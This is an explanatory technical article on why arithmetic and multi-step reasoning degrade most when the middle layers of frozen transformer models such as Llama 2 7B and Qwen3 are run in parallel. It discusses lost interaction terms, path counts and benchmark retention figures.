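# Why arithmetic and multi-step reasoning suffer most when transformer layers are run in parallel

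## What it means to run transformer layers in parallel

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, is a stack of layers with the same structure. Normally the layers run in a fixed order, and each one takes the combined result of the layers before it and adds its own output. When layers run in parallel, several of them receive the same input, and the model combines their results before continuing. Researchers do this to trained models partly to make them faster and partly to learn how much the layers depend on one another. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) found that running layers in parallel lowered scores gradually on every test they tried except mathematical word problems.

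### Inside a layer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Each vector then passes through the model's stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

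Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, often called the MLP. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token and copies in a weighted mix of their information, so the position of "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP then processes each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of language models, describes the MLP's role as transforming features and retrieving facts.

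If h(l) is the residual stream entering layer l, and f_l is everything the layer computes from it, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)).

The feed-forward part reads the stream after attention has written to it, so f_l(h) = Attn_l(h) + MLP_l(h + Attn_l(h)), and even a single layer has two sequential steps. The equation omits normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part reads it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) includes it explicitly. Omitting it is harmless for most purposes, but the size of the rescaling depends on the input, so changing what a layer reads also changes the rescaling.

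Applying the equation over and over gives the final stream as the original token vector plus the update from every layer:

h(L) = h(0) + f_0(h(0)) + f_1(h(1)) + … + f_(L−1)(h(L−1)).

Layer 20 computes its update from h(20), which already contains the updates of layers 0 to 19. If the updates were fixed quantities, shuffling the layers would not change the output, because a sum is the same in any order. How much layer 20's update depends on the earlier ones is an open question.

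### Rearranging a frozen model

The experiments use a frozen model, meaning its weights don't change after training. The model is usually Llama 2 7B, released by Meta in 2023, which has 7 billion weights in 32 layers. The experiments rearrange its middle layers. When Sun and colleagues compared the residual stream at different depths, they found that the vectors in the middle layers all pointed in similar directions, while those in the first few and last few layers differed from them. This shared format is probably why the middle layers can be rearranged at all, since a layer trained on the output of layer 15 can still make some use of the output of layer 12.

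In this example, the vector h enters a stretch of four middle layers, A, B, C and D. A(h) is the update that A computes from h. The layers below and above the stretch run as normal.

| Run | What the four layers do | Steps in sequence | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A, then B, then C, then D | 4 | All kept |
| Shuffled | A random order, such as C, A, D, B | 4 | All kept |
| Reversed | D, then C, then B, then A | 4 | All kept |
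| Removed | For example A, then D, with B and C skipped | 2 | B and C lost |
| Parallel | All four read h; the model sums or averages the results | 1 | All kept |
| Pairwise parallel | A and B read h; C and D read the combined result | 2 | All kept |
| Looped parallel | All four read h; their combined result goes back to all four, here three times over | 3 | All kept, each used three times |

Papers can mean different things by "parallel layers". In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) add the updates in full, which for the four layers gives h + A(h) + B(h) + C(h) + D(h). Sun and colleagues average the layers' outputs, which gives h plus a quarter of each update. Both methods remove the order of the layers, but averaging also shrinks each layer's contribution, and shrinks it more in larger groups.

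The pairwise run comes from Calvo González and colleagues, who reasoned that swapping neighbouring layers should do less harm than swapping distant ones. With layers 15 to 19, for example, 15 and 16 run together, then 17 and 18 together, then 19 alone. Pairing layers 4 to 29 of Llama 2 7B this way cuts the longest chain of layers from 32 to 19. The researchers call the length of the shortened chain its "effective depth", though other authors measure effective depth differently.

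Sun and colleagues had a different reason for looping. They compare the layers to painters passing a canvas down a line. A painter who adds wheels may do nothing until there is a car on the canvas. In a single parallel run she sees only the original canvas, but in a second round she sees what the others painted in the first. Looping an averaged run also adds the shrunken updates several times, so any improvement could come partly from restoring the size of the updates, not only from restoring order.

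The column on weights matters because it affects what a result can show. If removing B and C hurts a task, the model may have needed the order of the layers, or it may have needed something stored in B or C. For example, *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that mathematics relies on a specific set of layers while factual recall has no highly critical ones, but this result comes from removing layers, so it fits either explanation. A parallel run is a cleaner test of order because it leaves every layer in place, although the version that Calvo González and colleagues built for speed averages some normalisation weights across each pair. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one, and Calvo González and colleagues tried merging neighbouring layers into one. Both variants belong with removal because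 they discard what made the layers different from each other.

Researchers tested the same idea on BERT before Llama 2. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) describes holding some layers in place, shuffling the rest into 100 random orders, and testing each result without retraining. Accuracy fell steadily as fewer layers kept their places. More recently, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that running layers 18 to 22 of the model Qwen3-8B a second time, again without retraining, raised its accuracy on part of a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

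### Serial composition and accumulated lookup

One hypothesis for why only some tasks need the middle layers to run in order is serial composition, in which a later layer depends on a result that an earlier layer wrote. Similarly, to post a letter to your sister's landlord, you have to find out who the landlord is before you can look up his address, so two people splitting those jobs would finish no sooner than one person doing both.

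The other hypothesis is accumulated lookup, in which each layer detects something in the input and adds evidence to the stream. Guessing where a photograph was taken works this way, because the road signs, the plants and the side of the road people drive on each provide some evidence independently, and you can weigh them in any order. Sun and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a collage and a precise architectural drawing.

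A later transformer layer can use what an earlier layer computed. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a small two-layer model and found a mechanism, the induction head, that repeats phrases seen earlier in the text. Suppose the model splits "Potters" into "Pot" and "ters", the word has appeared once, and "Pot" now appears again. An attention head (one of several units in a layer's attention part) in the first layer has marked each position with the token that came just before it. A head in the second layer searches for a position marked "preceded by Pot", finds "ters", and copies it. If both layers had read only the original tokens, the second would have had no marks to search for. The attention heads in their one-layer model amounted to look-up tables.

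The hypotheses need not exclude each other. In the same two-layer model, most heads took no substantial part in composition. A large model could likewise do mostly lookup, with a few chains of dependent steps that only some tasks require.

Csordás and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot send a result back to an earlier layer within a single pass. If it solves a problem serially in one pass, later steps should therefore happen in later layers, and longer problems should use more layers. Their measurements did not show this pattern, which is one reason to treat the serial account of mathematics as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

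### What the benchmarks ask for

The comparison between tasks rests on a handful of standard test sets, and these differ in more than how much reasoning they require.

GSM8K, the mathematical benchmark, is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues collected in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Four times two is eight dozen, eight dozen is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. The model writes out a solution but is scored only on the final number, which a blind guess would almost never get right. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, also scores GSM8K by exact match.

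ARC is a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams, usually with four options. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, divided it into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set. The Challenge Set holds the 2,590 questions that both a search engine and a program that counts which words occur together answered incorrectly. One question is which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it (its luster). ARC is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, which involve finding the rule behind patterns on a coloured grid. Sun and colleagues call ARC a test of "abstract" reasoning at one point, but they used the science questions. Clark and colleagues found that some ARC questions involve simple definitions, while others need several steps or a little algebra.

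In HellaSwag, the model reads the start of a scene, such as a woman outdoors trying to bath a dog, and picks the most likely of four continuations. Guessing scores 25% and humans score 95.6%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, give some reason to expect that such a task needs little serial work. They first studied SWAG, an older dataset of the same kind. When they scrambled the words inside each ending and trained and tested BERT on the result, it lost less than 10% of its performance. When they removed the scene and left only the endings, its score fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. Accumulated lookup would produce results like these. They are weak evidence about HellaSwag itself, though, because Zellers and colleagues built it to remove the cues that BERT had exploited.

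Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two nouns that could fill it, similar to "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big." Random guessing is therefore right half the time. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions on subjects from law to physics.

The remaining two sets have no answer options to choose from. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and the right word depends on the whole passage. Sun and colleagues score it by perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct word. In TriviaQA, the model writes short answers to factual questions. Clark and colleagues give "Who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009?" as a typical example. The set came with articles to read, but tests of language models often leave these out, so the model has to answer from its weights.

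### Serial work across layers and across tokens

One of the two places where a language model can carry out dependent steps is its stack of layers. While the model computes a single token, a higher layer can use the output of a lower one. The number of layers limits the length of this chain, so it can have at most 32 steps in Llama 2 7B, and fewer when layers run in parallel.

A model can also carry intermediate results forward in the text it writes. It writes one token at a time, and after each token it runs the whole stack of layers again on everything written so far. Once it has written "96", that number enters at the bottom of the stack like any word in the question, and every layer can use it. Writing out intermediate steps is called chain of thought. A solution of 100 tokens takes 100 passes through the stack, and each pass can use results that earlier passes wrote down.

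The second route matters a great deal on GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write its steps before the answer, and 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly. Part of that gap may arise because they also trained their models to call a calculator through annotations in the written steps, which a model that writes no steps presumably can't do.

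Running layers in parallel reduces the number of sequential steps across layers but not across tokens, which makes the trouble with mathematics more puzzling than it first appears. Multiple-choice benchmarks are usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives the options. The model writes nothing, so it can do serial work only across its layers. On GSM8K, it can write out every intermediate result. If GSM8K nonetheless suffers because of reduced serial computation, the dependent work has to occur within individual steps, such as choosing which two numbers from the story belong together, or retrieving 96 and 16 from earlier in the text before dividing one by the other.

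## What information a parallel run removes

A parallel run removes the effect that one layer's update would have had on the updates of later layers, though every layer still adds its own update. For two layers, you can write that effect down exactly.

### The lost term for two layers

Let h be the residual stream entering a pair of neighbouring layers, with f_1 the earlier layer and f_2 the later one. In sequence, the pair produces

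h + f_1(h) + f_2(h + f_1(h)).

In a parallel run that adds both updates in full, it produces

h + f_1(h) + f_2(h).

Subtracting the parallel output from the sequential one leaves the lost term:

f_2(h + f_1(h)) − f_2(h).

The earlier layer adds the same update to the residual stream whether the pair runs in sequence or in parallel, and layers above the pair can read it either way. In a parallel run, only the later layer has to work without it.

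Suppose the stream were a single number, h = 3, with f_1(h) = h/3 and f_2(h) = h²/10. The earlier layer adds 1. In sequence, the later layer receives 4 and adds 1.6, for a total of 5.6. In parallel, it receives 3 and adds 0.9, for a total of 4.9, so the lost term is 0.7.

Multiplying the slope of the later layer at h by f_1(h) gives a rough estimate of the lost term. In the example, the slope of h²/10 at 3 is 0.6, so the estimate is 0.6, while the true value is 0.7. For vectors, the slope is a matrix called the Jacobian, which records how much each entry of a layer's output changes when each entry of its input changes slightly. If J_2 is the Jacobian of f_2 at h, the lost term is roughly J_2 times f_1(h). *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes Jacobians with 4,096 rows and columns for Llama models, though its version also counts the input that each layer passes on unchanged.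 *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports an error of about 5% for this kind of estimate when the change to the input is small. A full layer update may not be small enough, and the estimate fails badly for a layer that responds only once its input passes a threshold.

The lost term is small if the earlier layer adds little to the stream, or if it adds a lot but in directions that the later layer hardly reads. Elhage and colleagues note that a single attention head often works with only 64 of the stream's hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two heads can easily use dimensions that barely overlap. The lost term is unlikely to be exactly zero, though, because normalisation rescales the stream by an amount that depends on the whole input.

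An earlier attention head can change where a later head attends or what it copies from there. A parallel run removes both effects at every token position. Elhage and colleagues point out that, without such interactions, a two-layer attention-only model is a one-layer model with more heads.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the lost term in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. They divided its length by the length of the update that the later layer actually writes. For neighbouring layers, the average ratio rose from 0.30–0.43 in the earliest training checkpoints they used to 0.52–0.80 in the last. The two vectors can point in different directions, and the ratio can exceed 1, so a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that half the update depends on the earlier layer.

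Kim and Lim then subtracted the term from the stream. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.3 in Amber 7B, the least affected model, and by a factor of 218 in OLMo 1B, the most affected. Subtracting a random vector of the same length raised it by factors of 1.2 and 18.6.

Subtracting the term for one pair is equivalent to running that pair in parallel, so these increases are hard to reconcile with the results of Calvo González and colleagues, who ran 13 pairs in parallel in Llama 2 7B and saw perplexity rise only from 6.2 to 9.1. The gap could be due to the different models or to Kim and Lim's inclusion of the earliest layers, where rearrangement does more damage. Kim and Lim used only Wikipedia text, so their results don't show whether the lost term is larger in mathematics.

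### Counting paths through more layers

With more than two layers, there are many more ways for one update to affect another. It is easiest to count them if every layer is linear, meaning that its update is a fixed matrix times its input, such as f_1(h) = W_1h. Two layers in sequence then produce

h + W_1h + W_2h + W_2W_1h.

Each term is a path the input can take. It can skip both layers, go through either one alone, or go through both. A parallel run keeps the first three terms and loses the fourth, W_2W_1h.

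Each layer added to a sequential run doubles the number of paths, because every existing path can either go through the new layer or skip it. M layers in sequence therefore have 2^M paths. In parallel, they have M + 1 paths, one through each layer and one that skips them all. For M = 10, that is 1,024 paths in sequence and 11 in parallel.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie introduced this way of counting in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). They applied it to image-recognition networks that also add each layer's output to a running total, and noted that reordering layers removes some paths and creates others that were absent during training. Running ten linear layers in parallel keeps 11 paths and drops the other 1,013, while reversing the layers keeps the same 11 and replaces the rest with paths in the wrong order.

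The path count exaggerates the loss because long paths tend to be weak. If the stream were a single number and each of the ten layers added a tenth of its input, a sequential run would turn 1 into 1.1^10, or about 2.59, while a parallel run would turn it into 2. The missing 1,013 paths are 99% of the total but contribute only 23% of the result. Veit and colleagues found something similar in a trained 110-layer network, where most of the training signal travelled along paths 10 to 34 layers long.

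Path counting is exact only for linear layers, as one referee objected in the NIPS reviews of that paper (2016). Attention, the MLP and normalisation are all non-linear, so f_2(h + f_1(h)) does not split neatly into one part for each path. The referee counted only one more term than layers in a non-linear network. On that count, sequential and parallel runs have the same number of terms but differ in the input each layer receives. Another referee suggested, more simply, that such networks survive the loss of a layer because each update is small compared with the sum of all the updates.

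*Transforming Rank* (2026) shows that the Jacobian of a whole stack does expand into 2^M paths, so the larger count correctly describes how the output responds to a very small change in the input. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) extends path expansions to non-linear layers by approximating each layer with the first few terms of a Taylor series.

Kim and Lim isolate longer chains without assuming that layers are linear. For three layers, they take the output of all three in sequence, subtract the output of each pair, add back the output of each single layer, and subtract the input. If the layers are linear, this leaves exactly W_3W_2W_1h, the path through all three. Late in training, the length of the remaining vector was between 0.36 and 0.74 times that of the last layer's update, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 at the earliest checkpoints. For chains of six layers, the ratio rose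 from at most 0.07 to between 0.37 and 1.40. Training therefore seems to build long chains as well as short ones, although part of the increase could come from earlier layers writing larger updates, which the ratio does not correct for.

Unlike a frozen language model, a network trained with parallel layers from the start can adapt to them, and can sometimes do without the long chains. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, trained a 14-layer image network with ten parallel functions in each block. Its error on a standard image test was 6.42%, compared with 6.61% for an ordinary 110-layer network with the same number of weights.

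### A two-step question and a one-step question

Suppose a model has to complete "The currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands is the". Its country layer adds "Japan" to the stream if the stream contains "Mount Fuji". Its currency layer adds "yen" if the stream contains "Japan". Otherwise they add nothing. Japan is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that the prompt doesn't state.

| Run | First step | Second step | Final stream |
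|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The country layer adds Japan | The currency layer adds yen | Mount Fuji, Japan, yen |
| Reversed | The currency layer adds nothing | The country layer adds Japan | Mount Fuji, Japan |
| Parallel, summed | The country layer adds Japan; the currency layer adds nothing | None | Mount Fuji, Japan |
| Looped twice, summed | The country layer adds Japan; the currency layer adds nothing | The country layer adds Japan again; the currency layer adds yen | Mount Fuji, Japan (twice), yen |

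The lost term here is "yen", everything the currency layer would have written. The Jacobian would capture none of this loss. Without any trace of Japan in the stream, a slight change to the input doesn't change the currency layer's output, so the layer's slope is zero.

The parallel run still leaves Japan in the stream. If a layer above the parallel layers could also turn Japan into yen, the model would get the answer anyway. Real models also don't follow this example exactly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a transition between the two steps at layer 5 of a trained model, while *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps follow the order of the layers in GPT-J and Llama 3.

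Suppose the question is "Which animal has fur, barks and fetches sticks?" One layer responds to the fur, another to the barking and another to the sticks, and each adds 0.5 of evidence for "dog". The total is 1.5 whether the layers run in sequence, in any order, or in parallel with their updates summed. Each layer adds the same amount whether or not the others have run, so every term lost by running them in parallel is zero.

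### Chains in shuffled and paired layers

If k layers must run in a particular order, a random shuffle keeps them in that order with probability 1/k!, because they can appear in k! equally likely orders and only one works. The chance is 1 in 2 for two layers, 1 in 6 for three and 1 in 24 for four. The number of other layers in the shuffle doesn't affect this probability.

Sun and colleagues averaged their results over ten random layer orders. Any particular chain of four layers has about a 65% chance of being out of order in all ten, and reversing the layers always breaks a chain of two or more.

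Redundant layers make a shuffle less likely to fail. If either of two layers could turn Japan into yen, a shuffle would fail only when both came before the country layer, which happens a third of the time rather than half.

Running layers in pairs cuts far fewer connections than running them all together. Four layers have six connections from an earlier layer to a later one, and running them in the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 removes only two, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. The 13 pairs in Llama 2 7B cut 13 of the 325 connections among 26 layers, or 4%. Ten layers run in pairs keep 3^5, or 243, of their 1,024 linear paths, compared with 11 when all ten run together. Groups of three cut three connections each, and Calvo González and colleagues found that they did worse than pairs.

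These figures treat all connections as equally important. If layers mostly depend on their immediate neighbours, a pairwise run does more harm than they indicate, since it cuts about half of the connections between neighbours. Any chain that uses three consecutive layers loses at least one connection. Shifting the pairs by one layer, to 2–3 and 4–5, would cut the other half, so a task that relies on one neighbouring connection should fail under one pairing but not the other.

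The fast version that Calvo González and colleagues built for their benchmark tests keeps some connections within a pair of layers. It adds both layers' attention outputs to the stream before either MLP reads it. The later layer's MLP can therefore still use the earlier layer's attention output, and the earlier layer's MLP receives the later layer's attention output, which it never did in training. Good scores from this version are slightly weaker evidence that the layers are independent than good scores from a strict parallel run would be.

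### Summing and averaging

Averaging the outputs of M parallel layers, as Sun and colleagues do, gives

h + (f_1(h) + f_2(h) + … + f_M(h))/M,

so each layer contributes only 1/M of what it would in a summed run. The three layers that recognise a dog now add 0.5 between them instead of 1.5. If the layers below had already given "fox" a score of 0.8, the model would switch from dog to fox, even though none of the three layers needed to read another's output. Normalisation would not correct this, because it rescales the whole vector and leaves fox ahead of dog.

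A parallel run can therefore fail both because its updates are too weak and because it loses the order of the layers. This might explain why Sun and colleagues' parallel run did worse than running the layers in reverse, a result they called curious. Both lose the same chains, but reversal keeps every update at full size.

If each layer writes the same update in every round of a looped run, r rounds restore r/M of its normal contribution. Three rounds bring the evidence for "dog" back to 1.5, and six would overshoot to 3. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, which is what we would expect if looping helped mainly by restoring the size of the updates.

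When parallel layers are run repeatedly, a step that depends on another layer's output recovers more slowly than the step it depends on. Suppose the currency layer writes yen in proportion to the amount of Japan it reads, and the model averages the two layers' outputs. The first round adds half the usual amount of Japan and no yen. The second round adds the other half of Japan, but the currency layer reads only the first half, and averaging halves its response, so yen reaches only a quarter of its usual amount.

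For linear layers, a chain of k layers reaches a strength of C(r, k)/M^k after r rounds, where M is the number of layers in the run and C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of r. With ten layers and ten rounds, a layer that works alone recovers its full strength, a two-layer chain recovers 45%, and a three-layer chain recovers 12%. If there are as many rounds as layers, the figures for the two chains approach 1/2 and 1/6 as M grows, which are the chances that a random shuffle keeps each chain in order.

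### What each hypothesis predicts

The predictions below assume that a task depends entirely on serial composition or entirely on accumulated lookup, and that layers outside the rearranged stretch cannot make up for the damage.

| Run | Serial composition | Accumulated lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Works in 1/k! of orders for a chain of k layers | Little change |
| Reversed | Fails, and does worse than shuffling | Little change, as with shuffling |
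| Pairwise parallel, summed | Fails only if two consecutive steps of the chain share a pair | Little change |
| Parallel, summed | Fails, as with reversal | Little change |
| Parallel, averaged | Fails | Gets worse as the group grows |
| Looped parallel, averaged | Recovers with more rounds, more slowly for longer chains | Recovers fully when there are as many rounds as layers |

Running layers in parallel and averaging their updates can't distinguish the two hypotheses by itself, because both predict that a large group of layers will do badly. Summing the updates instead of averaging them can distinguish the hypotheses. So can comparing reversed layer order with shuffled order, because only serial composition predicts a difference between their results.

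Both columns assume that a layer without its usual input adds nothing or works as normal. A real layer might instead add something misleading, particularly if it is far from its usual position. Performance would then drop even on tasks that need only lookup, and it would drop more with reversal than with shuffling.

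## Running the test on a frozen model and comparing tasks

Sun and colleagues (AAAI 2025) ran most of the rearrangements from the table of predictions on one model and one set of benchmarks. They averaged the layers' outputs in every parallel run and published curves without a table of values. Calvo González and colleagues partly fill both gaps by adding the updates at full size and reporting their accuracies as numbers.

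### The procedure

Sun and colleagues mainly test Llama 2 7B with its weights frozen. They leave the first and last layers alone and rearrange a block in the middle. The block starts as the central layer and grows by one layer on each side, so it contains 1, 3, 5 and eventually 31 of the 32 layers. At each width they test the model on ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K, WinoGrande and LAMBADA. For the shuffled run, they average the scores over ten random orders.

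The first experiments, on LAMBADA, made much smaller changes, skipping one layer at a time or swapping it with its neighbour. Either change did little harm in the middle of the stack, but skipping an early layer was catastrophic.

Raw accuracies from different benchmarks are hard to compare because guessing scores differently on each. If a model falls from 75% to 50% on a four-option test, it is still well above the 25% that guessing would score. The same fall on WinoGrande, with two options, leaves it no better than a coin toss. Sun and colleagues therefore rescale each benchmark so that guessing scores 0 and the unmodified model scores 1. For accuracies, this is the same as chance-corrected retention:

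retention = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance).

In the example, retention is 50% on the four-option test and 0% on WinoGrande.

The comparison between runs uses the median of the rescaled scores on five benchmarks. GSM8K could fall to zero while the other four held up, and the median would barely move. The overall ranking of the runs therefore describes the typical benchmark, and a ranking on mathematics alone could be quite different.

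### How the tasks and runs compared

In the single parallel run, scores on every benchmark except GSM8K declined gradually as the block widened. Across most of the runs, including removal, reversal and the parallel run, GSM8K and ARC declined most steeply, while WinoGrande and HellaSwag declined less. Reversing or shuffling the layers lowered scores gradually overall.

Looped parallel runs and shuffling lowered the median score the least, followed by reversal, the single parallel run, and removal. Filling the block with copies of the central layer was by far the worst, and quickly reduced the model to guessing.

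That last result seems odd because a copied layer sounds less destructive than a missing one. When Sun and colleagues skipped five middle layers, the residual stream kept roughly its usual pattern of similarity from layer to layer. When they repeated the central layer in place of those five, the vectors drifted apart and behaved differently in the final layers. They attribute this to the repeated update pushing the stream out of the format that later layers can use.

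Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than "semantic" tasks such as HellaSwag, and that this fits some order-dependent reasoning within a single forward pass. They include a GSM8K answer about the cost of clothes, where the parallel model sets up the right calculations but gets the arithmetic wrong. Their evidence that the tasks differ is good, but the cause is less clear because GSM8K, unlike the other four tasks, also requires the model to write out a long answer.

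Mistral-7B, a 2023 model similar in design to Llama 2, showed almost the same pattern. Pythia-6.9B followed it only partly and was less tolerant of the changes, especially to layer order. Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Pythia's attention and MLP both take the layer's input, whereas Llama's MLP also receives attention's output. Pythia therefore starts with about half as many sequential steps, and might be less able to lose any. Shorter training is a less plausible explanation, since Kim and Lim found that the lost term grew during training.

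The BERT results are harder to use because the standard test procedure fine-tunes the model on each task, which gave it a chance to adapt to its new layer order. Sun and colleagues repeated the runs with the model frozen and only a new output layer trained. Looped parallel runs sometimes beat the unmodified model both with and without fine-tuning. This did not happen with Llama 2, where running layers two or three times in the otherwise normal model never improved on its usual score.

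Sun and colleagues tested the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 only by skipping layers. The three models followed similar curves when skipped layers were measured as a share of the total.

### Checking the predictions

Shuffling the layers did less harm than reversing them, as serial composition predicts. Sun and colleagues also suggest that this is because any random order keeps at least as many layers in their trained sequence as a full reversal does. But the layers' unfamiliar inputs could also explain the result, because reversal moves layers further from their usual positions, on average, than shuffling does.

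The individual scores behind each average of ten shuffles would be more informative than the average alone, because different kinds of damage can give the same average. If a task needs two particular layers in order, about half of the shuffles should leave it working and the other half should break it. If the damage comes from unfamiliar inputs, most shuffles should do moderate harm.

The single parallel run did worse than reversal, which neither hypothesis predicts unless averaging matters. Calvo González and colleagues summed the updates instead. In their tests, the unmodified Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 6.2 on general text. Shuffling ten layers from layer 15 onwards raised it to 9.1, and running ten layers from layer 17 onwards in parallel raised it to 9.3. With full-size updates, a parallel run is therefore about as good as a shuffle. Much of the parallel run's poor result in *Transformer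 Layers as Painters* is probably due to the averaging, although the shuffled and parallel blocks start at different layers and perplexity on general text is a weak measure of arithmetic ability.

Looping the parallel run three times improved it considerably. The exception was a block of one layer, where there was nothing to repair and the model simply ran its central layer three times. The formula for linear layers gives a sense of what three rounds can restore:

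| Layers in the block | Strength of a layer working alone | Strength of a two-layer chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 33% |
| 9 | 33% | 4% |
| 15 | 20% | 1% |

For wide blocks, three rounds restore a useful part of each layer's own update and almost none of the chains. Real layers are not linear, but most of the improvement on the median benchmark probably came from restoring the size of the updates.

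Sun and colleagues tried up to 28 rounds and found that wider blocks needed more. This is consistent with restored order as well as restored update size, because a wider block also breaks more chains. The best number of rounds was roughly proportional to the number of layers, except in blocks of 29 and 31 layers. Those blocks include layers near both ends of the stack, which don't share the middle layers' format, and one round per layer would have taken more than the 28 rounds tried.

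To separate the two explanations, one could run a simple control that keeps the layers in their normal order but shrinks each update to its size in the averaged run. If GSM8K accuracy still collapsed, its collapse in the parallel run would be little evidence that order matters. Sun and colleagues did not include this control.

### Running neighbouring layers in pairs

The pairwise runs avoid the problem of shrunken updates. For two layers with attention parts A_1 and A_2 and MLPs F_1 and F_2, the fast version that Calvo González and colleagues built works in two stages:

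u = h + A_1(h) + A_2(h)

output = u + F_1(u) + F_2(u).

When the model is split across several graphics processors, they have to stop and exchange results twice for each pair of layers run in parallel, compared with four times when the layers run one after the other.

In a normal run, the second layer's attention and MLP can each use what the first layer's attention and MLP wrote, which makes four connections. The fast version keeps only the one from the first layer's attention to the second layer's MLP. A calculation could survive if the first layer's attention fetches a number and the second layer's MLP uses it, but it would fail if the second layer's attention needed a result from the first layer's MLP. Calvo González and colleagues were surprised that the fast version worked without retraining. In a later version of the paper, each layer also keeps its own normalisation weights, so averaged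 weights can't explain the losses in that version.

Perplexity determines which layers to pair. The best stretch ends at layer 28 in Llama 2 7B and at layer 25 in Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller Meta model from 2024 with 28 layers. The heaviest reported settings use nine pairs in Llama 2, covering layers 10 to 28, and eight in Llama 3.2, covering layers 9 to 25. The table gives accuracy before and after pairing, and the chance-corrected retention calculated from it. PIQA tests whether a model can pick which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work.

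| Benchmark | Chance | Llama 2 7B | Retention | Llama 3.2 3B | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 45.8% → 35.2% | 49% | 56.1% → 31.1% | 20% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 52.0% → 44.9% | 74% | 48.7% → 36.5% | 49% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 81.1% → 76.8% | 92% | 78.1% → 64.8% | 75% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 78.2% → 73.7% | 92% | 75.6% → 64.1% | 77% |
| PIQA | 50% | 80.1% → 78.3% | 94% | 79.9% → 73.2% | 78% |

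The ranking is almost the same in the two models. HellaSwag and PIQA hold up well, as we would expect if they rely on accumulated lookup. The ARC Challenge Set loses much more than the Easy Set, even though both contain school science questions. WinoGrande does worse than we would expect of a "semantic" task. In Llama 3.2 it falls from 72.1% to 62.3%, a retention of 55%, which is much closer to ARC-Challenge's retention than to HellaSwag's.

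The MMLU result is the most surprising. People usually describe MMLU as a test of knowledge, and a pairwise run keeps every weight in which the model could store knowledge. So on the simplest version of the serial account, MMLU scores should have changed in the same way as HellaSwag scores.

Calvo González and colleagues also report that scores decline gradually at first and then drop sharply. The sharp drop begins after seven pairs in Llama 2 7B and five in Llama 3.2 3B. In two newer models that Alibaba released in 2025, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B, it begins after seven and nine pairs. They conclude that larger models are more robust. Larger models do tolerate more pairs, but the 14B model has 40 layers and the 3B model has 28. In all four models, the number of pairs at which the drop begins is between 18% and 23% of the total number of layers, so the advantage of size is modest.

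An average over all the benchmarks hides most of the differences between tasks. In the 2026 journal version, Calvo González and colleagues report that pairing layers makes Llama 2 7B 1.19 times as fast and lowers its average accuracy by only 1.5%. The change in accuracy on a particular task could be very different.

### Mathematics in pairs

The first Llama 2 results did not include GSM8K, but the later version of the paper reports both GSM8K and MMLU for the same instruction-tuned models, so the two benchmarks can be compared directly. Chance accuracy on GSM8K is close to zero, so retention is the new accuracy divided by the old.

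| Model | Pairs | GSM8K | Retention | MMLU | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 9 | 23.0% → 7.0% | 30% | 47.3% → 42.7% | 80% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 85.0% → 53.8% | 63% | 70.2% → 68.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B | 9 | 85.0% → 3.6% | 4% | 70.2% → 44.1% | 42% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5 | 82.3% → 61.6% | 75% | 78.8% → 77.9% | 98% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 82.3% → 75.4% | 92% | 78.8% → 77.4% | 97% |

GSM8K scores fall more than MMLU scores in every row. These results are better evidence than the parallel runs of Sun and colleagues that mathematics is unusually fragile, because here the updates keep their full size and most of the layer order is intact. The effect also isn't limited to Llama 2 or to models that were already poor at mathematics. Qwen3 4B solved 85% of the problems with its layers unmodified, and lost more than a third of that score when only five pairs ran in parallel.

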